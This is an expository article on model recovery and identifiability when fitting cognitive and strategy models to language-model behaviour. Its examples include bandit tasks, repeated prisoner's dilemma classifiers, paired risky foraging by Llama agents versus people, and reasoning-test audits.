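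Another analysis in the same paper shows that conclusions about exploration can depend on the candidate model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a rule in which each machine's score is its average payout plus random noise that shrinks as the player gains experience with that machine. Under this rule, o3-mini explored too little, and the researchers say it did not do the directed exploration it needed. But o3-mini showed more directed exploration than people in the two-machine task when the softmax rule was used.

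A model recovery test could show whether these rules can be told apart. It would need to simulate players with the coefficients fitted to language models, including some that believe the payouts are fixed and some with long-lasting habits. The candidate models should also include UCB. Plain UCB gives every choice but one a probability of zero, so a single departure would rule it out. Speekenbrink describes two versions that avoid this, one that makes a share of its choices at random and one that uses a softmax rule. If the fitting procedure often misclassified a UCB player that believes payouts are fixed as a Kalman player that avoids uncertainty, the language models' negative φ would not be evidence that they avoid uncertainty.

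## Strategies of language models in repeated games

In a repeated game, unlike with a slot machine, the other player can respond to earlier moves, and its responses determine which parts of a strategy an observer sees. Researchers have tried to identify the strategies language models follow in these games by comparing the models' moves with a short list of textbook strategies. These strategies are the candidate models for model recovery, and several of them produce exactly the same moves against some opponents.

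### Four strategies for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version discussed here, players try to keep their penalties low. Each receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives 10. Defecting lowers a player's own penalty whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players play repeatedly, each can base its next move on the earlier rounds.

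The table shows what four standard strategies do on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Situation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | C | D | C | C |
| Both cooperated | C | D | C | C |
| Only the opponent defected | C | D | D | D |
| Only the player defected | C | D | C | D |
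| Both defected | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move after a penalty of 0 or 2 and switches after a penalty of 6 or 10.

### Identical moves from different strategies

Suppose the opponent cooperates in every round. A player who always cooperates, one who plays tit-for-tat and one who plays win-stay-lose-shift will then all do the same, because tit-for-tat has nothing to retaliate against and win-stay-lose-shift keeps getting a good outcome. The record is equally probable under all three strategies, so an analyst who starts out equally confident in them will still be so after a thousand rounds. The strategies are observationally equivalent in this experiment, which means that more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

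Occasional errors help a little to distinguish the strategies. Suppose each of the player's moves is wrong with probability ε = 0.05. After an accidental defection, win-stay-lose-shift keeps defecting because the defection went unpunished. It continues until its next error, which takes 20 rounds on average, so in the long run it cooperates only half the time. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both return to cooperating at once, tit-for-tat because the opponent has just cooperated. Both cooperate 95% of the time, and each possible record has the same probability under both strategies, however long the game lasts.

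Even win-stay-lose-shift often goes undetected in a short game. An error in the last round has no later moves to affect, so only errors in the first nine rounds of a ten-round game can help reveal the strategy. With a 5% chance of error in each round, the chance of making none in those nine rounds is 0.95⁹, or 63%.

A recovery test with this opponent would reveal the problem, because the confusion matrix rows for always-cooperate and tit-for-tat would be the same apart from sampling error. Simulating longer games would not change that.

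### Choosing the opponent's moves

Only rounds in which two strategies prescribe different moves can separate them. If the player follows one of the two, each such round increases that strategy's lead in log-likelihood by an average of

(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.05 this is 2.65, which multiplies the odds of the true strategy over the other by about 14. The other rounds add nothing. The table shows when each pair of strategies disagrees after the first move.

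| Pair of strategies | They disagree after a round in which |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate and tit-for-tat | the opponent defected |
| Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift | the player defected |
| Always cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift | exactly one of the two defected |
| Always defect and tit-for-tat | the opponent cooperated |
| Always defect and win-stay-lose-shift | both made the same move |
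| Always cooperate and always defect | anything happened |

An opponent who never defects provides no evidence to distinguish always-cooperate from tit-for-tat, while one who defects four times before the last round provides an expected lead of 10.6. An opponent who always defects makes tit-for-tat hard to distinguish from always-defect, because the two then differ only in their first move. The design rule is to list the situations in which the candidate strategies disagree and choose an opponent whose moves often create those situations.

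Without errors, three rounds are enough to separate all four strategies. If the opponent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, always-cooperate plays CCC, always-defect plays DDD, tit-for-tat plays CDC and win-stay-lose-shift plays CDD. With errors, the opponent has to defect several times.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes experiments in which language models play against programmed opponents with fixed strategies, so every model faces the same opponent behaviour. When language models play each other, their tendencies determine which situations arise, and two cooperative players may never produce the evidence needed to tell their strategies apart.

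### A classifier trained on textbook players

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues used ten-round games of this second kind in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025). The study builds on FAIRGAME, a software framework in which language models play repeated games against each other.

The researchers simulated players that followed the four strategies, with either no errors or an error rate of 5%. They then trained several classifiers to identify the strategy behind a sequence of moves. The best was an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence in order, which reached about 94% accuracy on simulated play with 5% errors. For each language model player, the LSTM assigned each of the four strategies a probability. The researchers kept only games in which the top strategy had a probability above 0.9 for both players.

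Huynh and colleagues do not report what share of games this cut-off removed, so it is unclear whether their percentages cover most of the games or only a few. In the games they kept, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most often labelled always-cooperate (31.7%), with win-stay-lose-shift close behind (29.6%). Mistral Large had the most even mix, with 29.9% tit-for-tat, 26.1% always-cooperate, 24.3% win-stay-lose-shift and 19.7% always-defect. Huynh and colleagues take this to mean that it had no dominant strategy.

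These percentages count labels, and one game can have several. The classifier names only one strategy per game, so the researchers used a set of rules to add every other strategy consistent with the moves. A game of unbroken mutual cooperation would count once each for always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, while a game of unbroken defection would count only for always-defect. A player might cooperate throughout 58% of its games, always with a cooperative partner, and defect throughout the other 42%. About 27% of its labels would go to each of the three cooperative strategies and 19% to always-defect. These percentages are close to Mistral Large's, although this player never reacts to anything within a game.

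The added labels also suggest that the classifier was sometimes far too confident, unless they allowed for approximate matches as well as perfect ones. If two strategies fit a game perfectly and have the same error rate, they should get the same probability, so neither should get more than 50%. A well-calibrated classifier would therefore leave such games below the cut-off, but labels were added to games above it.

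The paper's findings also conflict with each other. In the results section, most of Llama's labels are win-stay-lose-shift, but the researchers conclude that Llama frequently defaults to always-defect. Arabic has the most always-defect labels in the results section, followed by Vietnamese. In an appendix, English has the most, and Vietnamese is linked to unconditional cooperation. The researchers say the appendix repeats the analysis using only the classifier's labels, which may explain why the language results differ. If so, the finding about languages depends on how they labelled ambiguous games.

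### Confident labels for players outside the list

The classifier's 94% accuracy applies only to players who follow one of the four strategies it chooses among. The four probabilities always add up to 1, so if a player follows a fifth strategy, the classifier can still give one of the four a much higher probability than the others, even if that strategy fits the player's moves badly.

Suppose a player defects in every third round regardless of what happens, and its opponent defects in round one and cooperates from then on. Over ten rounds, the player breaks the always-cooperate rule three times, tit-for-tat four times and each of the other two rules seven times. With an assumed error rate of 5%, each additional break makes a strategy 19 times less likely, so Bayes' rule with equal priors gives always-cooperate a probability of 95%, which is above the cut-off. But a player who meant to cooperate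 every time would make three or more errors in only 1.2% of ten-round games. A trained network only approximates these probabilities, so its figure could differ, but it must also choose among the same four strategies.

Habit is a more realistic example. Against an opponent who always cooperates, win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move, whether that was to cooperate or defect. A player who repeated moves out of habit, regardless of the outcome, would play the same way, so some of the win-stay-lose-shift labels for Llama and GPT-4o might reflect habit. As in the earlier case of Claude's learning rates, the candidates do not include one that simply tends to repeat itself.

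*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, supports this concern. The researchers ran 10,000 ten-round games with five newer language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They estimated how often a model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and from these rates they calculated reciprocity and persistence. Reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperated after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is the same difference for the model's own previous move. Persistence was larger than reciprocity for all five models, though only modestly for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the four textbook strategies has any persistence by this measure.

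Han and colleagues also changed how they labelled games. A program first checks which strategies fit a game exactly and reports all of them. The classifier can rank these strategies but cannot replace them with others, and its output alone determines the label only if no strategy fits. The researchers use no confidence cut-off. They describe the labels as resemblances and do not claim that a language model is running the named strategy.

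This showed how weak the conditional labels were. Of all the tit-for-tat labels, 94.6% went to games that no strategy fitted exactly, and for win-stay-lose-shift the share was 97.1%. The share of games that exactly one strategy fitted varied widely. At most of the payoff scales, it was 3.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53.6% for Qwen3 235B.

At the largest payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano each broke the nearest of the four rules in about two rounds out of ten. A player who tossed a coin every round against a random opponent would break its nearest rule in only about three rounds out of ten.

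The new classifier was 98.5% accurate on synthetic play like its training data, which had error rates of 0% and 5%. Accuracy fell to 93.6% with 10% errors and 81.1% with 20%. Claude and GPT departed from the nearest rule close to 20% of the time. All the synthetic players had random opponents, which defect often enough to expose the differences between strategies. The language models played copies of themselves, and a copy that cooperates throughout exposes very little of those differences. Against such an opponent, with no errors and equal numbers of players following each strategy, no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy, because it could recognise every always-defect player but would have to guess among the other three strategies.

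### Checking that the record holds enough information

A test on synthetic play can still answer the narrower question of whether the record contains enough information to identify a strategy from a known list. Wang, Wang and colleagues used this check in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, an October 2026 study where language models observed games instead of playing them. Each language model read the record of a rock-paper-scissors game between two programmed players and had to name both players' strategies.

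The list had 19 strategies. Sixteen played rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities, such as 50%, 25% and 25%, regardless of the opponent's moves. The other three responded to the opponent's last move by copying it, playing the move that beats it, or playing the move that loses to it. The records were 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds long, with 150 games at each length.

Longer records did not help the language models and often made them less accurate. As the records grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87% to 66% for players with fixed probabilities and from 70% to 42% for reactive players. This might be because the records did not contain enough information to identify the strategies, or because the language models failed to use it.

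To decide between these explanations, the researchers gave the same records and the same list of strategies to a maximum-likelihood estimator, a short program that chooses the strategy with the highest log-likelihood. For a strategy with fixed probabilities, each move has its listed probability. For a reactive strategy, the move prescribed by the rule has probability 1 − ε, and each of the other two has probability ε/2. The estimator identified every player correctly at every record length, with almost all of the probability on the correct strategy. The records therefore contained enough information to identify the strategies, so the language models' mistakes must have come from how they processed the records.

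The format of the records also affected GPT-5-mini's accuracy. Presenting the same 100-round records as a table raised it from 72% to 98% for fixed-probability players but lowered it from 58% to 29% for reactive players.

The perfect score at 100 rounds is surprising, though. A player with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% has two close neighbours on the list, one with 50%, 33% and 17% and the other with 50%, 17% and 33%. If the moves were independent random draws, as Wang and colleagues describe, even an ideal estimator should mistake this player for one of its neighbours in more than a fifth of 100-round records. Perhaps the simulated records matched the intended probabilities more closely than random draws would. The main conclusion does not depend on this, because such mistakes should be very rare by 1,000 rounds, where the language models did worst.

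Reactive players are usually easy to identify even in 100 rounds, because their moves follow a fixed rule. However, some opponents can make them hard to tell apart from other players. For example, against an opponent that always plays rock, a player who copies the opponent's previous move will play rock from the second round on, just like the player on the list who always plays rock.

The same check would be useful for FAIRGAME. Researchers could simulate the four strategies against the recorded moves of the language models' opponents, then see how often a maximum-likelihood estimator identifies the right strategy. The recorded opponents would not respond to the simulated player's moves, but the test would still show which games contain enough information to separate the four strategies. It would not show that a language model follows any of them. Wang and colleagues knew that the right strategy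 was among their candidates because they had programmed the players, whereas a language model's strategy may not be among the four.

### Room for "none of these"

A confidence cut-off does not solve this problem, because low confidence can mean that several strategies fit equally well. An ideal classifier with a cut-off of 0.9 would discard a game of unbroken mutual cooperation, which fits three strategies perfectly, but would keep the player who defects in every third round, even though none of the strategies fits that player.

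An absolute-fit threshold rejects a label when even the best-fitting strategy explains the moves poorly. If players break their own rule by mistake in 5% of rounds, a researcher could reject any label whose rule the player breaks three or more times in ten rounds. This would wrongly reject only 1.2% of players who follow the rule. But ten rounds are too few to reliably detect most players who follow none of the candidate strategies. A player who tosses a coin every round would pass as a follower of one of the four strategies about 20% of the time. In a 100-round game, rejecting labels at 11 or more breaks would exclude true followers about as rarely and would almost never accept the coin-tosser.

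The coin-tosser can also serve as a "none of these" candidate. It assigns any ten moves a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Always-cooperate assigns the moves of the player who defects in every third round a probability of only 0.00009. Adding the coin-tosser to the list lowers the probability of always-cooperate from 95% to 8%, while the coin-tosser gets 91%. The coin-tosser is also the wrong explanation, since the player follows a regular pattern, but its high probability is a useful warning that the list lacks a good candidate.

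Researchers can then add candidates, including ones written by a program search. Obvious candidates include two from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a generous tit-for-tat that forgives a defection 10% of the time and a suspicious one that starts by defecting. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compares a language model's moves with a list of strategies chosen to cover more than 75% of the human play in earlier studies, so the list can leave up to a quarter of even human play unexplained.

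A longer list of strategies also creates more ties. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which estimates how common different strategies are among people playing against an AI opponent, limits its list to the most common ones. It warns that with short games, a large set of strategies risks overfitting and may be impossible to tell apart from the data.

The FAIRGAME list does not include grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. In *Playing Against the Machine*, an estimated 55.6% of people who could communicate with the AI before play used this strategy. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found the same unforgiving behaviour in GPT-4.

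Grim trigger can also pass any test of absolute fit. Suppose the opponent defects in round three and cooperates in every other round. Grim trigger cooperates for three rounds and defects for the remaining seven. Win-stay-lose-shift does the same, because its defections keep earning a penalty of 0. A classifier would label the player win-stay-lose-shift with near certainty, and a count of broken rules would be zero. The two strategies would differ if the opponent defected again in round four. Both players would then have defected, so win-stay-lose-shift would return to cooperating in round five, while grim trigger would keep defecting.

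## Joint risky decisions by pairs of language model agents

Many studies pick one winning candidate explanation for each subject and report the share of subjects each candidate won. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports such shares for language model agents and for people who made risky decisions in pairs. These shares depend on how often the comparison picks the wrong candidate. If that error rate differs between agents and people, it can create a false difference between the two groups or hide a real one.

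### Foraging in front of a predator

In the task, a player chooses one of nine locations in a row, with a predator at the far end. Location x is worth x² points, from 1 at the near end to 81 at the far end, but a player who is attacked loses 10 points. Attacks are more likely closer to the predator, and players have to learn the probabilities from experience. There are two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

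Each player forages alone for 120 rounds and then plays 60 rounds with a partner. In each joint round, each player predicts their partner's choice and then chooses privately. The pair forages at the midpoint of the two choices and shares the outcome. Each player then says how much of the credit or blame is their own.

*Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging* describes the two preregistered studies, with 250 and 514 participants, that the 764 people came from. All 800 agents ran on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at a sampling temperature of one. Without further instructions, the fitted risk attitudes of such agents varied only about half as much as people's, so Okada and colleagues gave each agent a short persona, labelled averse, neutral or risky. They had tested eight candidate texts, and the two most cautious made every agent stay at location 1 in every round. The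 "averse" persona they kept is an instruction to seek the highest average payoff. They formed 100 pairs from each of four combinations of personas.

### Three ways to treat a partner

All three candidate models share the same account of learning. The player keeps an estimate V(x) of the probability that location x is safe, updates it after each round and passes part of the update on to nearby locations. The value of a location is

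Q(x) = V(x) · x^(2θ) − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

The parameter θ is the player's attitude to risk, with values below 1 for caution and above 1 for boldness. Q is then rescaled to run from 0 for the worst location to 1 for the best, which gives Q̃. A softmax rule turns the final score L(x) of each location into a choice probability, with the inverse temperature β fixed at 5 for every player. The candidates differ only in L:

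Individual learner: L(x) = Q̃(x)

Shifted risk attitude: L(x) = Q̃(x), computed with θ + Δ in place of θ

Partner weighting: L(x) = w · O(x) + (1 − w) · Q̃(x), where O(x) = exp(−(x − x̂)²/2)

Here x̂ is where the player predicted the partner would go, and O is a narrow bump around it. The partner-weighting formula above applies when w is zero or positive. When w is negative, the bump moves to the opposite side of the player's own favourite location and gets the weight |w|. For example, if a player's favourite is location 6 and it expects its partner at 4, choosing 8 would bring the midpoint back to 6. Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, which describes the human study, calls this counteracting. A selfish player who understands the midpoint rule would therefore have a negative w, and one who ignores the partner would have a w of zero.

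The risk shift Δ does not take the partner into account, so it also includes any general change in boldness between the two phases. This change was small. Between the solo and paired rounds, the average agent moved forward by 0.15 locations and the average person moved back by about 0.1. Okada and colleagues report that the cautious member of a pair compromised more among agents (0.67 locations against 0.36), while the bold member compromised more among people (0.54 against 0.34). The general change in boldness accounts for this reversal. Without it, each member moved towards the other by about 0.5 locations among agents and 0.4 among people.

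Social influence could also act on the choice probabilities after the softmax step, which none of the three foraging candidates includes. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, a study of people who gamble while someone watches, compares candidate models in which the observer affects utility, risk preference or the choice probabilities themselves.

### The winning shares and a correction to them

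Okada and colleagues fitted every candidate to each player's 180 choices and selected the one with the lowest BIC.

| Candidate model | Free parameters | Best for people | Best for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner weighting | 4 | 67.9% | 52.8% |
| Shifted risk attitude | 4 | 20.9% | 28.9% |
| Individual learner | 3 | 11.1% | 18.4% |

The weight w averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. It was zero or negative for 22% of people and 42% of agents. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents gave less weight to their partners.

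The released human fits had stored the likelihoods of the two losing candidates under different schemes, which would have put the human share for partner weighting at 90%. When Okada and colleagues recomputed every participant's likelihoods under a single scheme, the share fell to 68%. The difference is about 170 of the 764 people, which is larger than the gap between people and agents.

A mismatch like this could arise if one file held the log-likelihood of all 180 choices and another held only that of the 60 paired ones. The candidate with fewer choices in its total would then look far better, because each missing choice removes a negative number from the sum. A recovery test could miss this error if the researcher fitted the simulated data with new, consistent code. The confusion matrix could then look excellent while the real comparison still used the old files. To catch the error, the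 simulated fits have to go through the same files and scripts as the real ones.

The structure of these candidates also allows a check that takes less computation. Setting w = 0 or Δ = 0 reduces the larger candidates to the individual learner, so all three must then give the same log-likelihood for the same choices and remaining parameters. After fitting, neither larger candidate should have a lower maximum log-likelihood than the individual learner, apart from small errors in the parameter search. A player who chose at random would have a log-likelihood of 180 × ln(1/9), or −395.5, which provides a reference value for checking the scale.

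### From winning shares to true shares

Okada and colleagues report no model recovery or parameter recovery test in the paper or its appendices. Suppose that a share p of agents really follow the partner-weighting rule. Let r be the recovery rate, the probability that BIC selects this candidate when it generated the data, and let f be the false-selection rate, the probability that BIC selects it when another candidate did. The observed share q is then

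q = pr + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With hypothetical rates of r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an observed share of 53% means a true share of 55%, so the errors nearly cancel. With r = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the same 53% means a true share of 86%.

The comparison with people is even more sensitive to these rates. If r = 0.8 and f = 0.2 for people, their observed share of 68% corresponds to a true share of 80%. If r = 0.6 and f = 0.1 for agents, their true share is 86%, and they are more likely than people to take their partners into account. The second pair of rates cannot be right for people, because the partner-weighting rule would then win for only 60% of them even if everyone followed it, which is below the observed 68%.

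The rates are estimated from simulations, so they also have errors. If r = 0.6 is an estimate from 100 simulated agents, its standard error is about 0.05. The corrected share would be 96% if r were 0.55 and 78% if r were 0.65, instead of 86%. The observed 53% has a smaller standard error, under 2 percentage points.

With three candidates, f is no longer a single number, since it depends on which of the other two generated the data. The confusion matrix C keeps these cases apart. If πᵢ is the true share of candidate i and Cᵢⱼ is the probability that candidate j wins on data from candidate i, the observed shares are

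qⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢCᵢⱼ, or in matrix form q = Cᵀπ

The true shares are then π = (Cᵀ)⁻¹q. Here is a hypothetical matrix:

| Generating model | Partner weighting wins | Shifted risk wins | Individual learner wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner weighting | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shifted risk attitude | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Individual learner | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Applying it to the agents' observed shares gives true shares of 69% for partner weighting, 28% for a shifted risk attitude and 3% for the individual learner, so nearly all of the individual learner's wins would be mistakes.

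The matrix has no inverse if two rows are identical, and inverting it is unstable when one row is almost a mixture of the others. If many simulated shifts Δ were close to zero, the lower two rows might be 0.15, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, 0.40, 0.45. The corrected shares would then be 69%, 121% and −89%. A change of one percentage point (eight agents) in the observed shares could move the last two figures by 20 points each. The 69% for partner weighting would remain stable because its row is still clearly different from the other two. An analyst should then merge the two confusable candidates and report only how many agents follow the partner-weighting rule. Forcing all shares to lie between 0 and 1 would remove the impossible values but would not help tell the two candidates apart.

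Recovery tests need to be much larger when there are more candidate models. *Actual or counterfactual?*, by Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, compared ten language models' judgements of responsibility with seven cognitive models. A confusion matrix for seven candidates has 42 independent entries, compared with six for three candidates.

An analyst can also compare candidates by their average score, as Sugawara and Katahira did with their simulated learners. *Social conformity is a heuristic when individual risky decision-making is disrupted* reports simulations of four candidate models of people's risky choices in a social setting. At the group level, the generating model always fitted best. For individual simulated participants, it won more often than any other model, but the others won often enough that the paper calls the candidates "not well-dissociable". It suggests nesting as one possible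 reason. Partner weighting also has the best average BIC among the foraging agents, which is better evidence than the 53% but does not show how many agents follow the rule.

### Why agents and people need separate tests

The confusion matrix depends on the parameters used in the simulations, and these differ between agents and people. The fitted θ reached its upper limit of 1.5 for 29% of agents but only 5% of people. The agents were also much more predictable. The average BIC of the partner-weighting candidate implies that it typically assigned a probability of about 33% to an agent's actual choice and 18% to a person's, compared with 11% for random guessing.

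This difference matters because β is fixed. The candidate models' starting safety estimates fall evenly from 1 at location 1 to 1/9 at location 9. With these estimates and θ = 1, a player's favourite is location 6, and the individual learner gives it a probability of 36%. Suppose this player ignores its partner, chooses location 6 every time and expects its partner there too. The individual learner cannot fit such consistent choices, because β cannot rise. Partner weighting can fit them, because its bump around location 6 is much narrower than the player's own preference. At w = 1 it gives location 6 a probability of 75%. Each such choice raises the log-likelihood by 0.73, so four of them offset the penalty for the extra parameter.

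A consistent agent with a like-minded partner could therefore seem to care about the partner. The sign of w is also hard to determine in this situation, because reflecting the bump about the player's favourite leaves it almost where it was. Values of 0.5 and −0.5 would then predict nearly the same choices. The fitted weights for the different pairs fit this description:

| Pair | Median gap between solo averages | Mean w | Standard deviation of w |
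|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Averse and neutral | 1.57 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Risky and neutral | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Risky and averse | 4.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| People | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Agents with similar partners had larger weights on average, and their weights were more spread out. These agents may have been more willing to accommodate a similar partner, but individual learners with a high β could produce the same pattern.

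A recovery test that simulated every agent with β = 5 would miss the problem, because the simulated agents would be noisier than the real ones. The simulations should include individual learners as consistent as the real agents, while the fits keep β at 5 as in the published analysis. The obvious fix is to fit β freely, perhaps with one value for the solo rounds and another for the paired rounds. Each type of pair needs its own confusion matrix, because the overall 53% depends on the mix of pairs, which Okada and colleagues chose.

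The simulations also need each player's prediction x̂, which none of the candidates provides. The partner-weighting formula takes x̂ as given, so the researcher has to add a rule for how players predict each other or reuse the recorded predictions.

Low variability can also make a parameter harder to estimate. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, a study of people, reports poor recovery of the parameter that governs randomness in predictions about others. The researchers suspect that participants learned so quickly that their predictions did not vary enough. A badly estimated w could affect another finding about the foraging agents. People with a larger w showed less egocentric bias, which is the amount by which the credit they claimed for successes exceeded the blame they accepted for failures (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the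 correlation was −0.15, and it almost disappeared after Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between partners. They infer that the agents' judgements of responsibility were decoupled from compromise. But errors in w weaken any correlation with it, so researchers should test parameter recovery for each population before drawing that inference.

### A compromise that the formula misses

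The partner-weighting rule also poorly describes players who meet halfway. Suppose the player whose favourite is location 6 expects its partner at location 2 and has w = 0.5. The formula gives location 2 a probability of 25%, location 6 14%, and location 4, the midpoint, only 9%. Almost none of the added probability around the partner's location remains two steps away, so the rule predicts that the player will either choose the partner's location or stay near its own favourite.

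A player who always chose location 4 would fit this rule badly at any positive weight. The shifted-risk candidate would fit better, because lowering θ from 1 to 0.6 moves the player's favourite from location 6 to location 4. The comparison would then mistake a deliberate compromise for a change in risk attitude. Risky agents paired with averse ones may be an example. The average choices of the two personas were 4.0 locations apart in the solo rounds and, judging by the reported spread of choices, less than 2.8 apart in the paired rounds, yet their mean w was only 0.12. Simulating players who aim for a point between the two preferences would show which candidate the comparison selects for them.

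### Testing for reciprocity round by round

Partner weighting won in both populations, but it holds w constant and doesn't include any response to a partner's concessions. Okada and colleagues tested for such a response with a regression that predicted how far a player would move in the next round from d, the player's location minus the partner's, and s, the partner's latest step.

next step = b₀ + b₁d + b₂s + terms for captures

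A negative b₁ means players move back towards their partner, and move more when they are further away. Okada and colleagues interpret a negative b₂ as reciprocity, because it means a player responds to a partner's approach by approaching too. For people, b₁ was −0.371 and b₂ was −0.147. For agents, b₁ was −0.076 and b₂ was −0.016, with a standard error of 0.010, so the test detected no reciprocity. Okada and colleagues conclude that agents reached human-like compromises without reciprocating as people do.

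However, two players who ignore each other would also produce negative coefficients. A player who happens to be unusually far forward in one round will tend to move back in the next, and is also likely to be ahead of the partner at the time. This makes b₁ negative. The partner's step s has no relation to the player's next step, but it is correlated with d, which includes the partner's location. If the partner's choices vary around a stable average, the covariance of d and s is exactly −½ times the variance of s. The least-squares condition for b₂ is then

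b₂ · var(s) − ½b₁ · var(s) = 0, so b₂ = b₁/2

For people, this predicts a b₂ of about −0.19 without any interaction, and the observed value of −0.147 is no stronger. For agents, it predicts −0.04. The calculation leaves out the capture terms and the differences between players in the full regression, so the exact baseline has to come from simulation. Still, the finding that agents show no sign of reciprocity is better supported than the contrast with people, because this regression does not establish reciprocity in people either. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging* also reports that people's compromise depended on whether the partner reciprocated, which may rest on other evidence.

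Researchers could get a baseline by matching each player's choices with those of someone from a different pair and rerunning the regression. This should remove any reciprocity, but the artefact would remain. They could also simulate pairs from each fitted candidate model and compare the coefficients with the real ones. If simulated people with a constant w gave the same b₁ and b₂ as the real people, researchers would have no reason from the data to add reciprocity to the candidate model.

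## Reasoning tests in which different procedures give the same answers

A language model can answer a reasoning question correctly by working it out or by taking a shortcut, such as remembering the answer. If both methods give the same answer to every question on a test, the score can't be used to tell which one the model used. The same problem arose in the prisoner's dilemma when the opponent never defected.

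Riddles are a simple example. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the literal answer is correct and the remembered one is wrong. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and did worse on altered versions of riddles they had memorised better.

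With only two explanations to separate, the researchers could see which questions they needed. This is harder with more explanations. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to check a test before giving it to any language model, called a protocol-level identifiability audit.

### Thirty-six ways to ask about one problem

Each test problem consists of some facts, some if-then rules and a statement to judge. The correct answer is TRUE if the facts and rules prove the statement, FALSE if they disprove it and UNKNOWN if they do neither. For example, if the problem says that Tom is a baker and that bakers rise early, the correct answer for the statement "Tom rises early" is TRUE. A logic program works out the correct answer in advance.

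Every problem comes in three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with an edit that does not. For example, when the original answer is TRUE, replacing "Tom is a baker" with "Tom is a tailor" changes it to UNKNOWN, while adding "Ruth owns a boat" leaves it unchanged.

The neutral edit is needed because language models also react to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

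The language model answers with the letter A, B or C, and the test uses all six ways of assigning these letters to TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. The researchers read the answer in two ways, called readouts. In generated choice, they take the letter the language model writes. In candidate scoring, they take whichever of the three letters the language model gives the highest probability. Three versions, six letter assignments and two readouts make 36 cells per problem.

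Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model responds selectively. A selective model answers the original correctly, gives the new correct answer after the answer-changing edit, and keeps its original answer after the neutral edit. It must do all three under every lettering and both readouts.

### Sorting seven procedures into classes

The analyst first specifies each procedure that a language model might be following as a small program that returns an answer for every cell. Luo and colleagues specified seven, of which only the first responds selectively. The table shows their answers to the problem about Tom, with written answers and the first lettering (A for TRUE, B for FALSE, C for UNKNOWN).

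| Procedure | Original | Answer-changing edit | Neutral edit | In the other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A | C | A | Always correct |
| Inert | A | A | A | Keeps its original answer after any edit |
| Reacts to any edit | A | C | C | Changes its answer after any edit |
| Fixed letter | A | A | A | Says A whatever A means |
| Lettering shortcut | A | C | A | Updates under only some letterings |
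| Fails under scoring | A | C | A | Wrong under candidate scoring |
| Succeeds only under scoring | A | A | A | Correct under candidate scoring |

(The paper describes the last two in almost the same words, but its results are only possible if one fails under scoring and the other when writing a letter.)

The analyst then chooses which cells to record, runs every procedure on them, and groups procedures that give identical answers into equivalence classes. If the ideal procedure shares a class with a faulty one, the test can't show whether a language model responds selectively.

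All seven procedures answer A on the original problem, so it cannot distinguish them. After the answer-changing edit, four switch to C and three stay at A. The neutral edit then separates out the procedure that reacts to any edit. Candidate scoring separates the last two procedures in the table from the rest, which leaves two pairs: the ideal procedure with the lettering shortcut, and the inert procedure with the fixed-letter one. Adding the other five letterings splits both pairs. For example, when A stands for FALSE, the fixed-letter procedure still answers A, while the inert one gives the new letter for TRUE.

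| Cells recorded | Number of cells | Classes | Faulty procedures that match the ideal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| + answer-changing edit | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| + neutral edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| + candidate scoring | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| + all six letterings | 36 | 7 | 0 |

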